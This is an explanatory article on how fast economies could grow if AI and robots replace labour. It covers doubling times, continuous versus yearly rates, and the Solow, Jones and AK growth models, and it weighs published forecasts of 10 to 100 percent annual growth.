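# Economic growth when AI can replace labour: doubling times, growth rates and the evidence

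## Doubling times and the rule of 70

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at near 2% a year for well over a century. At that rate, it doubles every 35 years, or about once in a working life. Some people who build or write about artificial intelligence (AI) now expect far faster growth. They reason that AI systems and robots may come to do work that now needs people, and that factories can make machines much faster than a country can raise and train more workers. They usually give their forecasts as growth rates, but doubling times make it easier to grasp the difference between 10% and 30% growth.

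*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of these forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. An economy doubles in 7.3 years at 10% and in 5.0 years at 15%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 of 30% a year, which would double the economy in 2.6 years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings" when they think about the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year, or one doubling every year.

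All three forecasts are less precise than those figures suggest. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei gave a wider range of 10 to 20%, and growth of 20% would double the economy every 3.8 years. He ruled out growth of 300%, or two doublings a year, which he gave as the rate at which computing power for AI was then increasing. (He had just said that computing power was tripling every year, which is growth of 200%.) Aschenbrenner's full phrase, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, is "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year", so his range starts at 30% and includes the rate Amodei ruled out. Douglas did not say how long the doublings would take. Two doublings over the 2030s would take growth of about 15% a year, which is inside Amodei's range, while one doubling every year would leave the economy 1,024 times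 as large after ten years. Moll and Imas chose the most extreme natural reading, and others would imply much slower growth.

### What the percentages measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP corrected for price changes. If every price doubled and nothing else changed, GDP would double but real GDP would stay the same. The growth rate is the percentage by which real GDP rises in a year.

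Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, told Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians cannot count it directly, as they can tonnes of steel. They work out how much the output of each good has grown, average those growth rates weighted by each good's share of spending, and chain one year's average to the next. A good that accounts for 1% of spending therefore adds about one percentage point to growth in the year its output doubles, whether it is salt or computing power. For the same reason, an economy with ten times the real GDP may have only twice as many houses and haircuts but a thousand times as much of something else.

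Anton Korinek, an economist who works on AI, conceded on the podcast Clearer Thinking that GDP misses love and a beautiful environment, and that it rises when more crime forces people to hire more security guards. He still thought it a good indicator from one year to the next, because the things it misses do not change that quickly. That defence fits an economy growing at 2%, but it is weaker for one that doubles every three years, where much of what GDP misses might also change quickly.

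A growth rate can describe total output or output per person. Total output grows at roughly the growth rate of output per person plus that of the population, so if total output grows 3% while the population grows 1%, output per person grows just under 2%. People who argue about AI and growth switch between the two measures, sometimes within a paragraph. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) describes growth in output per person as constant for 150 years at the frontier, meaning in countries that already use the best available technology. Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth", 30% a year, applies to the total output of the world. The bet reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is about whether US real GDP per person will rise 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak. Measuring from the peak excludes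 growth that only makes up for an earlier fall. An economy that shrinks by 10% and then recovers the lost ground grows 11% in the second year but is no larger than before.

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he worried growth might reach 50% in and around Silicon Valley and hardly change elsewhere. An economy's growth rate is the average of its parts' rates, weighted by their shares of output. If one part grows at 50% and the rest at 2%, the whole economy grows at 10% only if the fast part already produces a sixth of output. A forecast of 10% growth could therefore be correct even if most people notice very little change.

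### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Growth compounds, which means that each year's growth comes on top of the growth of the years before. An economy of 100 that grows 5% a year reaches 105 after one year and 110.25 after two; the extra 0.25 is growth on the first year's growth. After *T* years at a growth rate *g*, written as a fraction (0.05 for 5%), the economy is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting size. It has doubled when

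(1 + *g*)^*T* = 2.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides (the natural logarithm, ln, of a number is the power to which 2.718... must be raised to produce it) brings *T* down from the exponent, and dividing gives the exact doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

The exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where *g* is the annual growth rate. Since ln 2 is 0.693 and ln(1 + *g*) is very close to *g* when *g* is small (ln 1.02 is 0.0198), this is about 0.693/*g*, or 69.3/*g* with *g* in per cent. Rounding 69.3 up to 70 makes the division easier and gives the rule of 70: the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent.

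| Yearly growth rate | Exact doubling time (years) | Rule of 70 (years) | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 | 70.0 | 1.16 |
| 2% | 35.0 | 35.0 | 1.35 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 23.3 | 1.56 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 14.0 | 2.08 |
| 7% | 10.2 | 10.0 | 2.76 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 7.0 | 4.18 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 8.14 |
| 18% | 4.2 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 51.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 32,768 |

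The rule is almost exact at 2%, the rate at which rich countries have grown. At higher rates it gives doubling times that are too short. The error is 4% of the true time at a growth rate of 10%, 12% at 30%, and 30% at 100%, where the rule gives a little over eight months instead of a year. Applying the rule to the AI forecasts therefore makes them sound somewhat more dramatic than they are.

The reason lies in the approximation. ln(1 + *g*) is a little less than *g*; to a closer approximation it is *g* − *g*²/2. Putting that into the exact formula adds a constant to the doubling time, half of ln 2, or about 0.35 years:

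*T* ≈ 69.3/*g* + 0.35, with *g* in per cent.

At 30% this gives 2.66 years against a true value of 2.64, and the error is less than three weeks throughout the table. Leaving out the 0.35 years makes little difference when doubling takes 35 years, but a good deal when it takes two and a half. The rule of 70 works without the constant at low rates because rounding 69.3 up to 70 offsets the omission at almost exactly 2%. An older rule divides 72 by the rate, and Luca Pacioli described it, without a derivation, in 1494. The statistician Howard Wainer notes in *How the Rule of 72 Can Provide Guidance to Advance Your Wealth*, published in Chance, that 72 has more whole-number divisors than 70, and for yearly compounding it is also more accurate near 8%.

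Errors in a doubling time compound over successive doublings. *The Rule of 70*, from the teaching site MRU, treats 35 years of growth at 10% as five doublings of seven years each, which makes the economy 32 times its starting size. The exact multiple is 28, so rounding accounts for about an eighth of the estimated final economy. The lesson's comparison with 2% growth still clearly holds, since at that rate the economy only doubles in 35 years.

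The rule also converts a doubling time into a growth rate. In MRU's example, house prices that double in six years have risen by about 11.6% a year; the exact figure is 12.2%. The exact formula is *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1, which lets us compare very different claims as annual rates. On 9 September 2026 Elon Musk posted that AI and robots would "more than double the global economy in less than 10 years" (Phillips 2026, *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*). Doubling in exactly ten years takes growth of 7.2% a year, so Musk was predicting that world output would grow faster than that on average.

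The economist Robin Hanson modelled the history of world output as a series of growth eras, each with a steady doubling time, and Aschenbrenner reprints the resulting table in Situational Awareness. The world economy took 230,000 years to double in the hunting era (growth of about 0.0003% a year), 860 years in the farming era (0.08%), 58 years in the commerce era that began around 1730 (1.2%), and 15 years from about 1903 (4.7%). These rates measure total output, so they include population growth. Musk's 7.2% is about one and a half times the rate in Hanson's last era, a large acceleration but far smaller than the jump from farming to commerce. Aschenbrenner's 30% would be a jump like those between earlier eras, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to under three.

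### Continuous rates

Economists' growth models mostly use continuous rates, and confusing these with yearly rates produces small discrepancies. A yearly rate compares this year's output with last year's. A continuous rate describes output that grows at every instant, with each bit of new output starting to grow at once. Suppose the rate is 18%. If the growth comes in two steps of 9%, the economy ends the year at 1.09 × 1.09 = 1.188 times its starting size. Twelve monthly steps of 1.5% bring it to 1.196. As the steps get smaller, the multiple approaches e^0.18, or about 1.197, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of the natural logarithm. So a continuous rate of 18% is equivalent to a yearly rate of 19.7%.

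An economy growing at a continuous rate *r* doubles in a time *T* for which e^(*rT*) = 2, so its doubling time is exactly ln 2 / *r*, or 69.3 divided by the rate in percent. A model economy that grows at a continuous 18% because machines do all its work doubles every 3.85 years, whereas one with a yearly rate of 18% takes 4.19 years. A yearly rate *g* is equivalent to a continuous rate of ln(1 + *g*). The two rates are nearly the same at ordinary speeds, since a yearly 2% is a continuous 1.98%. But a yearly 30% is a continuous 26.2%, and an economy that doubles each year has a continuous growth rate of 69.3%.

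This distinction also explains a slip in MRU's lesson. The lesson describes money that grows 5% a year, compounded yearly, but gives the exact doubling time as 13.86 years, which is the figure for continuous growth at 5%. With yearly compounding, the money doubles in 14.2 years, so the rule's answer of 14 years is slightly too short, rather than slightly too long as in the lesson.

### When the rate changes

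The formulas so far assume a constant growth rate, but people who forecast fast growth from AI expect the rate to rise over time. Continuous rates make a changing rate easy to handle because they can be added: compounding multiplies the yearly growth factors, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. The economy has doubled once its continuous yearly rates add up to 69.3 percentage points, in any order. A steady 2 points a year doubles it in about 35 years, and 30 years at 1 point followed by two years at 20 doubles it in about 32.

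An economy whose growth rate keeps rising has no single doubling time. If the continuous rate is 2% in the first year and rises by two percentage points every year after that, the running total of the annual rates goes 2, 6, 12, 20, 30, 42, 56, 72, and passes 69.3, the total needed to double, late in the eighth year. The rule of 70 gives 35 years at the starting rate and a little over four at the eighth year's 16%, so neither rate gives a good estimate of the first doubling time. The second doubling, at a total of 138.6, comes early in the twelfth year, about three and a half years after the first.

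The same calculation applies to Musk's ten-year doubling, which requires 69.3 points of growth in total, or just under 7 a year. If the world economy grew at 3% a year for the first four years, it would gain about 12 points and need the other 57 in the remaining six. It would then have to grow by 10% a year for those six years, compared with about 7% if growth were steady over the decade.

### Levels and rates

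A new technology can raise output without permanently raising the growth rate. Suppose it lets an economy growing at 2% a year produce 10% more than it otherwise would, and the gain takes ten years to arrive. Growth runs at about 3% for those ten years and then returns to 2%. Economists call this a level effect. The economy stays permanently 10% above its old path, which puts it almost five years ahead, but its doubling time returns to 35 years. A lasting rise in the growth rate from 2% to 3% looks the same for the first ten years. After 35 years, though, the economy is 2.8 times its starting size, compared with 2.2 times under the level effect. After 70 years, it is 7.9 times its starting size, compared with 4.4 times.

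On 18 September 2026, Musk guessed that AI would roughly double US growth the following year, from about 2% to about 4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). The forecast was for a doubling of the growth rate, not of the economy. If growth stayed at 4%, the economy would double in just under 18 years instead of 35. If it stayed at 4% only for the year he named, US output would end up about 2% higher than otherwise.

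Level effects can still be very large. Aschenbrenner uses the example of a country that raises its spending on science from 1% of GDP to 20%. In the growth theory he works with, the country's growth rate would eventually fall back to where it was, because each discovery takes more effort than the last, but output could grow much faster for decades first. People living through those decades would have trouble telling this from a permanent rise in the growth rate. A tenfold rise in output spread evenly over 15 years is growth of 16.6% a year, even if it is never repeated. The objection that fast growth cannot last therefore does not by itself refute a forecast of fast growth over ten or fifteen years.

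Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Someone who answers "twice as rich" has chosen 4.7% a year, because 2^(1/15) is 1.047. "Ten times as rich" implies 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are today. At the familiar 2%, people would be 35% richer after 15 years. Moll and Imas expect that most people asked this way would arrive at much lower growth rates than people asked for a growth rate directly.

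They may well be right about that, though they report no survey, and the exercise does not settle which level is plausible. A person who can picture robots building robot factories may find a tenfold rise easy to believe, and would then arrive at a growth rate of 16.6%. How startling 4.7% seems also depends on the comparison. Hanson estimates that the whole world economy has grown at that rate since 1903, but it is more than twice the rate at which output per person grows in the frontier countries, whose future Moll and Imas are discussing. The exercise does make it easier to see that 5% is fast growth and that 15% is much faster still. The last column of the table also helps with this, since it shows that after 15 years an economy growing at 15% is eight times its old size, and one growing at 30% is 51 times its old size.

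Moll and Imas add that a slow start makes the later growth steeper, and the method of adding up points shows how much steeper. Suppose growth stays at 2% for five years before AI has much effect. To be twice as rich in year 15, people would then need growth of 6.1% a year over the remaining ten years, and to be ten times as rich they would need 24.7%. If the slow period lasts ten years, the last five need growth of 10.4% a year for the doubling and 52% a year for the tenfold rise. Growth of 52% a year means doubling every 20 months.

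## Growth when the number of workers depends on population

No frontier economy has sustained anything near those rates. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), a review by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, reports that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it almost twentyfold. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those years, and growth did not speed up permanently after any of them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of lecture slides, offers a possible explanation, which is that growth would have slowed without these inventions. Nobody can check this, because we cannot observe how the United States would have grown without them.

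Around 1960 the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified two regularities of industrial growth. Output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and workers receive a roughly constant share of output as pay. This labour share has been about two thirds, with the rest going to the owners of capital (machines, buildings and other produced things used in production). Its stability is surprising because machines multiplied much faster than workers and took over many of their tasks. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call both regularities remarkably robust, while Jones thinks they describe the US economy well until 1980 and perhaps until 2000. Standard growth models try to explain both regularities, and in these models the number of people limits how fast an economy can grow.

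### Why more machines are not enough

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. A common one, known as the Cobb-Douglas function, is

*Y* = *K*^*a* (*BL*)^(1 − *a*).

Here *Y* is real GDP, *K* is capital and *L* is the number of workers. *B* measures how much each worker can do with the methods known at the time. If better methods let one worker do what two did before, *B* doubles, and output rises as if the workforce had doubled. Economists call a rise in *B* labour-augmenting technical progress. The exponent *a* is between 0 and 1 and is usually set to one third.

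If both *K* and *L* double, output doubles, as it would if the economy built a second copy of every factory and staffed it with a second workforce. If only the machines double, output rises by 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. With ten times the machines and the same workers, output is 2.15 times as large, so the average machine produces about a fifth of what it did before. Capital has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra machine adds less than the one before, because the same people have to work with more machines. Raising output tenfold with machines alone would take a thousand times as many.

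The exponent *a* also determines how income is divided. If firms pay for each input according to what its last unit adds to output, capital earns a fraction *a* of output and workers earn 1 − *a*, however many machines there are. In the tenfold example, each machine earns about a fifth as much as before, so total machine earnings rise 2.15-fold, the same as output. The formula therefore reproduces Kaldor's constant labour share, but only because it assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers, is one.

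### Solow's result

In the 1940s Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar worked with models in which each unit of output needed a fixed amount of capital. These models seemed to imply that poor countries with spare workers could double their growth rate by doubling their saving rate. Robert Solow recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), that this had sounded implausible to him, though he could no longer remember exactly why. His alternative, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), let firms vary the number of machines per worker, so that adding machines per worker brings diminishing returns.

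Suppose people save a fixed fraction *s* of output and turn it into new machines. Capital then grows at the rate *sY*/*K*, which is new machines divided by existing ones. The number of workers grows at *n* and their methods improve at *g*, so effective labour, *BL*, grows at *n* + *g*. Output growth is one third of capital's growth rate plus two thirds of effective labour's.

If capital grows faster than effective labour, it also grows faster than output. *Y*/*K* then falls, so saving adds a smaller percentage to capital each year, and capital growth slows. If capital grows more slowly than effective labour, *Y*/*K* rises and capital growth speeds up. Growth is steady only when capital, effective labour and output all grow at *n* + *g*, which means output per person grows at *g*. These long-run growth rates do not depend on the saving rate.

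Saving more raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose the workforce grows 1% a year, methods improve 2% a year, and people save 9% of output after replacing worn-out machines. Output then grows 3% a year, and capital is worth three years' output. If saving doubles to 18%, capital growth jumps from 3% to 6%, which lifts output growth to 4%. But because capital is now growing faster than output, growth slows, falling to 3.3% after 35 years. It eventually returns to 3%, with output 41% higher than it would otherwise have been. This level effect is slow, with part of the gain still to come after a century.

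Solow's original article treated technical progress as a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of capital and labour combined. In the long run, TFP growth of 1% a year raises output per person by 1.5% a year, because a richer economy also builds more machines. The multiplier is 1/(1 − *a*). (The article gives a lower long-run growth rate for output than for capital in this case, which is a slip: with a fixed saving rate the two must end up equal.)

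In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, automating a task moves it from labour to capital, which raises *a* and therefore the multiplier. If automation had lifted *a* from one third to one half, the TFP growth that once produced economic growth of 2% a year would now produce 2.7%, and the labour share would have fallen from two thirds to a half. Jones points out that both predictions are strongly inconsistent with the data for most of the twentieth century. One explanation is that people invented new tasks for workers as quickly as machines took over old ones. Another is that spending shifts towards the work machines cannot do, which keeps the labour share up.

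Solow's model explains why growth is steady but not how fast it is, because output per person grows at the rate *g*, which is an assumption. Trammell and Korinek put this rate at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. They also explain why progress should mostly make workers more productive. Machines accumulate as output grows and workers do not, so labour is the scarce input and inventors earn more by raising its productivity. This does not explain where better methods come from.

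### People as the source of ideas

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer emphasised that ideas, unlike machines, are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. Giving a million workers a computer each requires building a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once for all of them to use it. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker. Since people find the ideas, a larger population can find more of them, and everyone benefits from each one.

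Charles Jones built a growth model on this in 1995. In the version he gives in the 2022 review, the growth rate of productivity *A* is

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β.

*R* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the discoveries. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to raise productivity by another 1% as productivity rises. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate forever.

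For growth to be constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of *A*. Setting them equal gives

growth rate of *A* = λ × (growth rate of researchers) / β.

The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. In the long run it grows at the population growth rate, *n*, and productivity grows at λ*n*/β. Economists call the theory semi-endogenous because the model explains the research that produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Spending more on research has only a level effect, as saving more does in Solow's model.

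Whether β is above zero is an empirical question. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares US TFP growth in each decade since the 1930s with research effort. It measures effort as investment in research and other intellectual property, divided by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth fell by a little under half, so growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 41. At that pace, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

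This working paper estimates β at 3.4 for the US economy, assuming λ is one. The published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), estimates it at about 3.1, and Jones uses a round 3. With β at 3.1, research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year to keep TFP growing by 1% a year, so it has to double about every 23 years. The 13-year figure is shorter because TFP has grown faster than 1% a year.

Economists who preferred a β of zero explained such totals by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so research on each might be as effective as ever while the total effort is spread over more of them. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at single products. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, for cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of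 the firms they examined. One of their two measures for cotton rose, the only exception in their summary table. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same approach to three decades of data on firms in China and Germany and found the same decline.

Estimates of β range from 0.2 for computer chips, where research effort and results both grew enormously, to as high as 7 for corn. The figure for the whole economy is also uncertain. Firms may have shifted their research towards protecting their market position, in which case productivity per researcher would fall even if ideas were no harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that researchers' average ability fell as research drew in a larger share of the population. Allowing for that raises the ratio λ/β from about one third to about three fifths, so 1% productivity growth needs research effort to grow by about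 1.7% a year.

### Growth when researchers stop multiplying

With β at 3.1 and researchers growing at 1% a year, TFP grows by 0.32% a year and output per person by about 0.5%. Jones, who uses slightly different units, gets 0.3%. Either rate is at most a quarter of the historical 2%. Jones reconciles the two with a rough account of US growth in output per person since the 1950s:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
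|---|---|
| More years of schooling | 0.5 |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of workers and resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers doing research | 0.7 |
| Growth of the labour force, and so of the number of researchers | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The top four rows are level effects. Schooling rose from about four years per person in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but it is limited by lifespan and has already levelled off. The share of people who work, or who do research, cannot pass 100%. Only the growth in the last row can continue indefinitely. On this account, the steadiness of US growth is partly luck, because temporary gains happened to add up to about 2%.

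The split between the last two rows depends on Jones's assumption that a 1% rise in the number of researchers eventually raises output per person by a third of 1%. Studies of European immigration to the United States and of German resettlement after the Second World War put comparable effects of population at 0.7 to 1.3%. Jones suspects that these estimates are too high for a whole economy, because some of a region's gain is activity that moved from elsewhere. If they were right, population growth would account for far more of the 2%.

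If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would slow gradually. With TFP initially growing at 1% a year and β at 3.1, the growth rate would halve after 32 years and keep falling without ever reaching zero. TFP would take about 244 years to double, compared with 70 at a steady 1%, and the next doubling would take about 2,100 years. If the number of researchers fell, TFP would have a ceiling, which for a decline of 1% a year from the same starting point would be 58% above its present level. Jones calls this the "empty planet" scenario, in which living standards stagnate while the population disappears.

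Both cases are closer than they may sound. Women in high-income countries had about 1.7 children on average between 2015 and 2020, below the roughly 2.1 needed for a stable population. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the rich countries of the OECD plus China and Russia, growth slowed much less, from 3.2% a year between 1991 and 2003 to 3.0% afterwards, because China was hiring so many researchers.

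The number of researchers could still grow a lot. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research, and many who could do it well never get the chance, including women and people in poor countries. Jones estimates that multiplying the number of researchers by three to seven, as China, India and other countries develop, could raise annual growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for a century. That would help a great deal if growth were otherwise heading for 0.3%, but it is small next to the forecasts of 10% or 30% growth from AI.

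### Hands and minds

Population thus limits growth in two ways. It limits the number of production workers, and without more workers or better methods, each extra machine adds less output than the last. It also limits the number of researchers, which determines how fast methods improve. Machines could take over either production or research long before the other.

Research may well be automated first. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Eloundou and colleagues (2024) that ranked scientists and researchers as the most exposed to language models among 11 groups of jobs. Software could design experiments without being able to do physical work such as bricklaying. Robots might instead run farms and building sites while people still did the science.

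Trammell and Korinek work out long-run growth when machines do all the research but production still needs people. They take β as three times λ, so productivity grows a third as fast as research effort. With human researchers, research effort grows at the population growth rate, *n*, and productivity grows at *n*/3. With automated researchers, research effort grows as fast as capital, which grows as fast as output, at the rate of productivity growth plus *n*. Three times productivity growth therefore equals productivity growth plus *n*, so productivity grows at *n*/2. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises long-run productivity growth from 0.33% to 0.5%. If the population is constant, long-run growth is zero either way. The number of workers still limits research because people have to make the chips that the automated researchers run on.

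Growth could be much faster during the transition than in that long run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. Research effort could grow many times over before the shortage of people to build chips began to limit it. Trammell and Korinek also expect this research to bring forward the machines that can do everything else.

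Automating production changes the long-run growth rate. Solow worked through an example in 1956, using a production function in which machines can produce something without workers. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, but never less than a fixed minimum. If people save enough, capital outgrows the workforce forever and output per person rises without limit. The long-run growth rate is then the saving rate multiplied by that minimum output per machine, so saving more raises long-run growth, which it does not do when production needs workers.

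## Growth when machines can do all the work

The main argument for very fast growth from AI extends Solow's 1956 example to machines that can do every kind of work. It has five premises:

1. Output grows slowly because the number of workers grows slowly.
2. AI systems and robots can do every task that people do.
3. These machines can build more machines like themselves at a finite cost.
4. People put enough of each year's output into building them.
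5. No other input in fixed supply, such as land or energy, holds output back.

If all five hold, the economy grows as fast as its machines multiply, however slowly the population grows.

Solow's and Jones's models support the first premise, though not everyone explains growth this way. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find the argument persuasive but give some weight to the view that institutions matter more than the number of workers, in which case adding machine workers would increase growth less. People also disagree widely about whether some tasks will always need human workers. Even if machines could do everything, the economy might not grow quickly.

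### From the premises to a growth rate

In the Cobb-Douglas function, ten times as many machines raised output only 2.15-fold, because the number of workers stayed the same. Now suppose that robots and AI systems can do the workers' jobs. They are capital too, so investors can buy ten times the equipment and ten times the robots to go with it. Every input has then risen tenfold, and so has output. Capital no longer has diminishing returns, and output is proportional to it:

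*Y* = *AK*.

*K* now covers all capital, including robots and chips, and *A* is the yearly output of one unit of capital. (In Jones's formula, *A* stood for productivity.) People can still work, so total output is *AK* plus whatever they produce, but their share becomes negligible as machines multiply.

Each year people invest a fraction *s* of output, which adds *sAK* of new machines, while a fraction *d* of the old ones wears out. Capital therefore grows by *sAK* − *dK* a year. Dividing by *K* gives its growth rate, which is also the growth rate of output:

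*g* = *sA* − *d*.

Neither population nor better methods appear in this formula. *A* could stay the same forever and the economy would still grow exponentially.

Trammell and Korinek read *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If *A* is 0.5, a machine that only built copies of itself would take two years to make one. Machines also have to make the things people consume, so only a fraction *s* of their time goes into copying, and some of the copies only replace machines that have worn out.

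### 18% or 2% from the same formula

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates two economies in which machines take over the last human task, one after 20 years and the other after five. Growth in both settles at a continuous rate of 18% a year, compared with about 2% in a scenario where people always keep some tasks. In these economies, a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year and a tenth of capital wears out annually, so 18% growth requires investing 56% of output (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18).

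Few societies have ever invested close to that much. Erdil and Besiroglu say that 20% is in line with Western history and that East Asian countries have reached 40%. If Korinek and Suh's automated economy invested 25%, it would grow by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 2.5% a year.

Less productive machines give much the same result even if they last longer. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three and a half years of output, so that *A* is 1/3.5, or 0.286, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. If the economy invests 25% of its output, it grows at 0.25 × 0.286 − 0.05, or about 2.1% a year. That is about as fast as the United States has grown for 150 years, even though this economy has no labour constraint.

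When machines can do all the work, how fast the economy grows depends on how cheaply and quickly they can build more machines, how long those machines last and how much of their output is reinvested. Removing the labour constraint therefore does not produce fast growth by itself.

Nobody has measured *A* for an automated economy. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses Korinek and Suh's 18% as the central case for a growth calculator, but says he has no credible estimate of *A* for a capital stock that includes robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. He calculates that if 25% of output is invested and 5% of capital wears out each year, 18% growth would require *A* to be 0.92, almost twice Korinek and Suh's figure. The 18% therefore illustrates what full automation could do, and he presents it as a published benchmark rather than a forecast.

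### The price of a machine worker

Trammell and Korinek have a model that connects *A* to the price of a machine that can do one worker's job. Output depends on equipment and labour with the usual exponents, and a robot counts as one worker. Investors buy robots once they earn as much per dollar as equipment, which happens when the equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu put US capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or $424,000 per worker. A robot that could do everything a worker does, and was as durable as other equipment, would therefore be worth buying at any price below about $850,000.

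Rising wages make this condition easier to meet over time. Suppose the robot cost $2 million and never became cheaper. It would become profitable once equipment per worker reached $1 million, which would take about 43 years at 2% annual growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if anyone can build machines that do all work at a finite cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable.

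Robots may be profitable and still add little to growth. When robots have only just become profitable, *A* equals what a dollar of ordinary equipment earns in a year, which is about 0.11 if capital is worth three years of output. If 25% of output is invested, each robot would build about 0.03 of a new robot a year, less than the 0.05 that wears out. Growth would still depend on workers and better methods. The table below applies the model to the US figures, again assuming that capital is worth three years of output and that 5% of it wears out each year. It also assumes that methods stay at their present level.

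| Price of a machine that replaces one worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital (*A*) | Growth with 25% invested | Growth with 50% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0.18 | −0.4% | 4.2% |
| $200,000 | 0.29 | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| $100,000 | 0.46 | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| $50,000 | 0.73 | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| $25,000 | 1.16 | 24.1% | 53.2% |

Halving the price of a robot raises *A* by 59%, because two thirds of each dollar is spent on robots. A price of $200,000 gives roughly the 2% growth described above. Korinek and Suh's 18% growth would require a price of about $100,000 and an investment rate of 50%.

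Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation for AI workers that consist only of computing hardware. They estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000, and that at this price investing 20% of output would produce growth of 30% a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and at the high end of the range the hardware would cost ten times as much, so 30% growth would take the whole of output. The calculation also leaves out wear. If 30% of the machines wore out each year, which is plausible for chips, 30% growth would require investing 40% of output.

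It also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial robot, such as a spot-welding robot, costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, their formula would require people to invest 83% of output to reach 30% growth. The true figure would be lower, because much office work doesn't need a robot and a robot that runs day and night could replace several people. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite an estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them.

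### Would people invest enough?

In Solow's economy, diminishing returns lower the return on saving as capital accumulates, so people have less and less reason to save. When machines do all the work, the return never falls. Trammell and Korinek note that the interest rate then has to match the return on capital, since nobody would lend for less than they could earn by owning machines. In Korinek and Suh's economy the return is 50% a year, or 40% after subtracting wear. At 40%, compounded continuously, $100 grows to about $5,500 in ten years.

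Two things hold people back from saving even more. They are impatient, which Korinek and Suh represent by discounting the future at 4% a year. They also expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. Korinek and Suh assume that each 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by 2%. If consumption grows at 18% a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by 36% a year for that reason and by another 4% because of impatience. The total of 40% is exactly what saving earns, so people have no reason to save more or less than they do. This is how the model arrives at its growth rate:

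(0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18.

The growth rate depends heavily on the divisor. If a 1% rise in consumption lowered the value of an extra dollar by 1% instead of 2%, people would invest 92% of output and the economy would grow at 36% a year. If the value fell by 4%, they would invest 38% and growth would be 9%. In the 2% economy, where *A* is 0.286, people who responded to the return as Korinek and Suh assume would invest 52% of output rather than 25%. That change in the saving rate alone would raise growth from the historical rate to 9.8%, doubling output every seven years.

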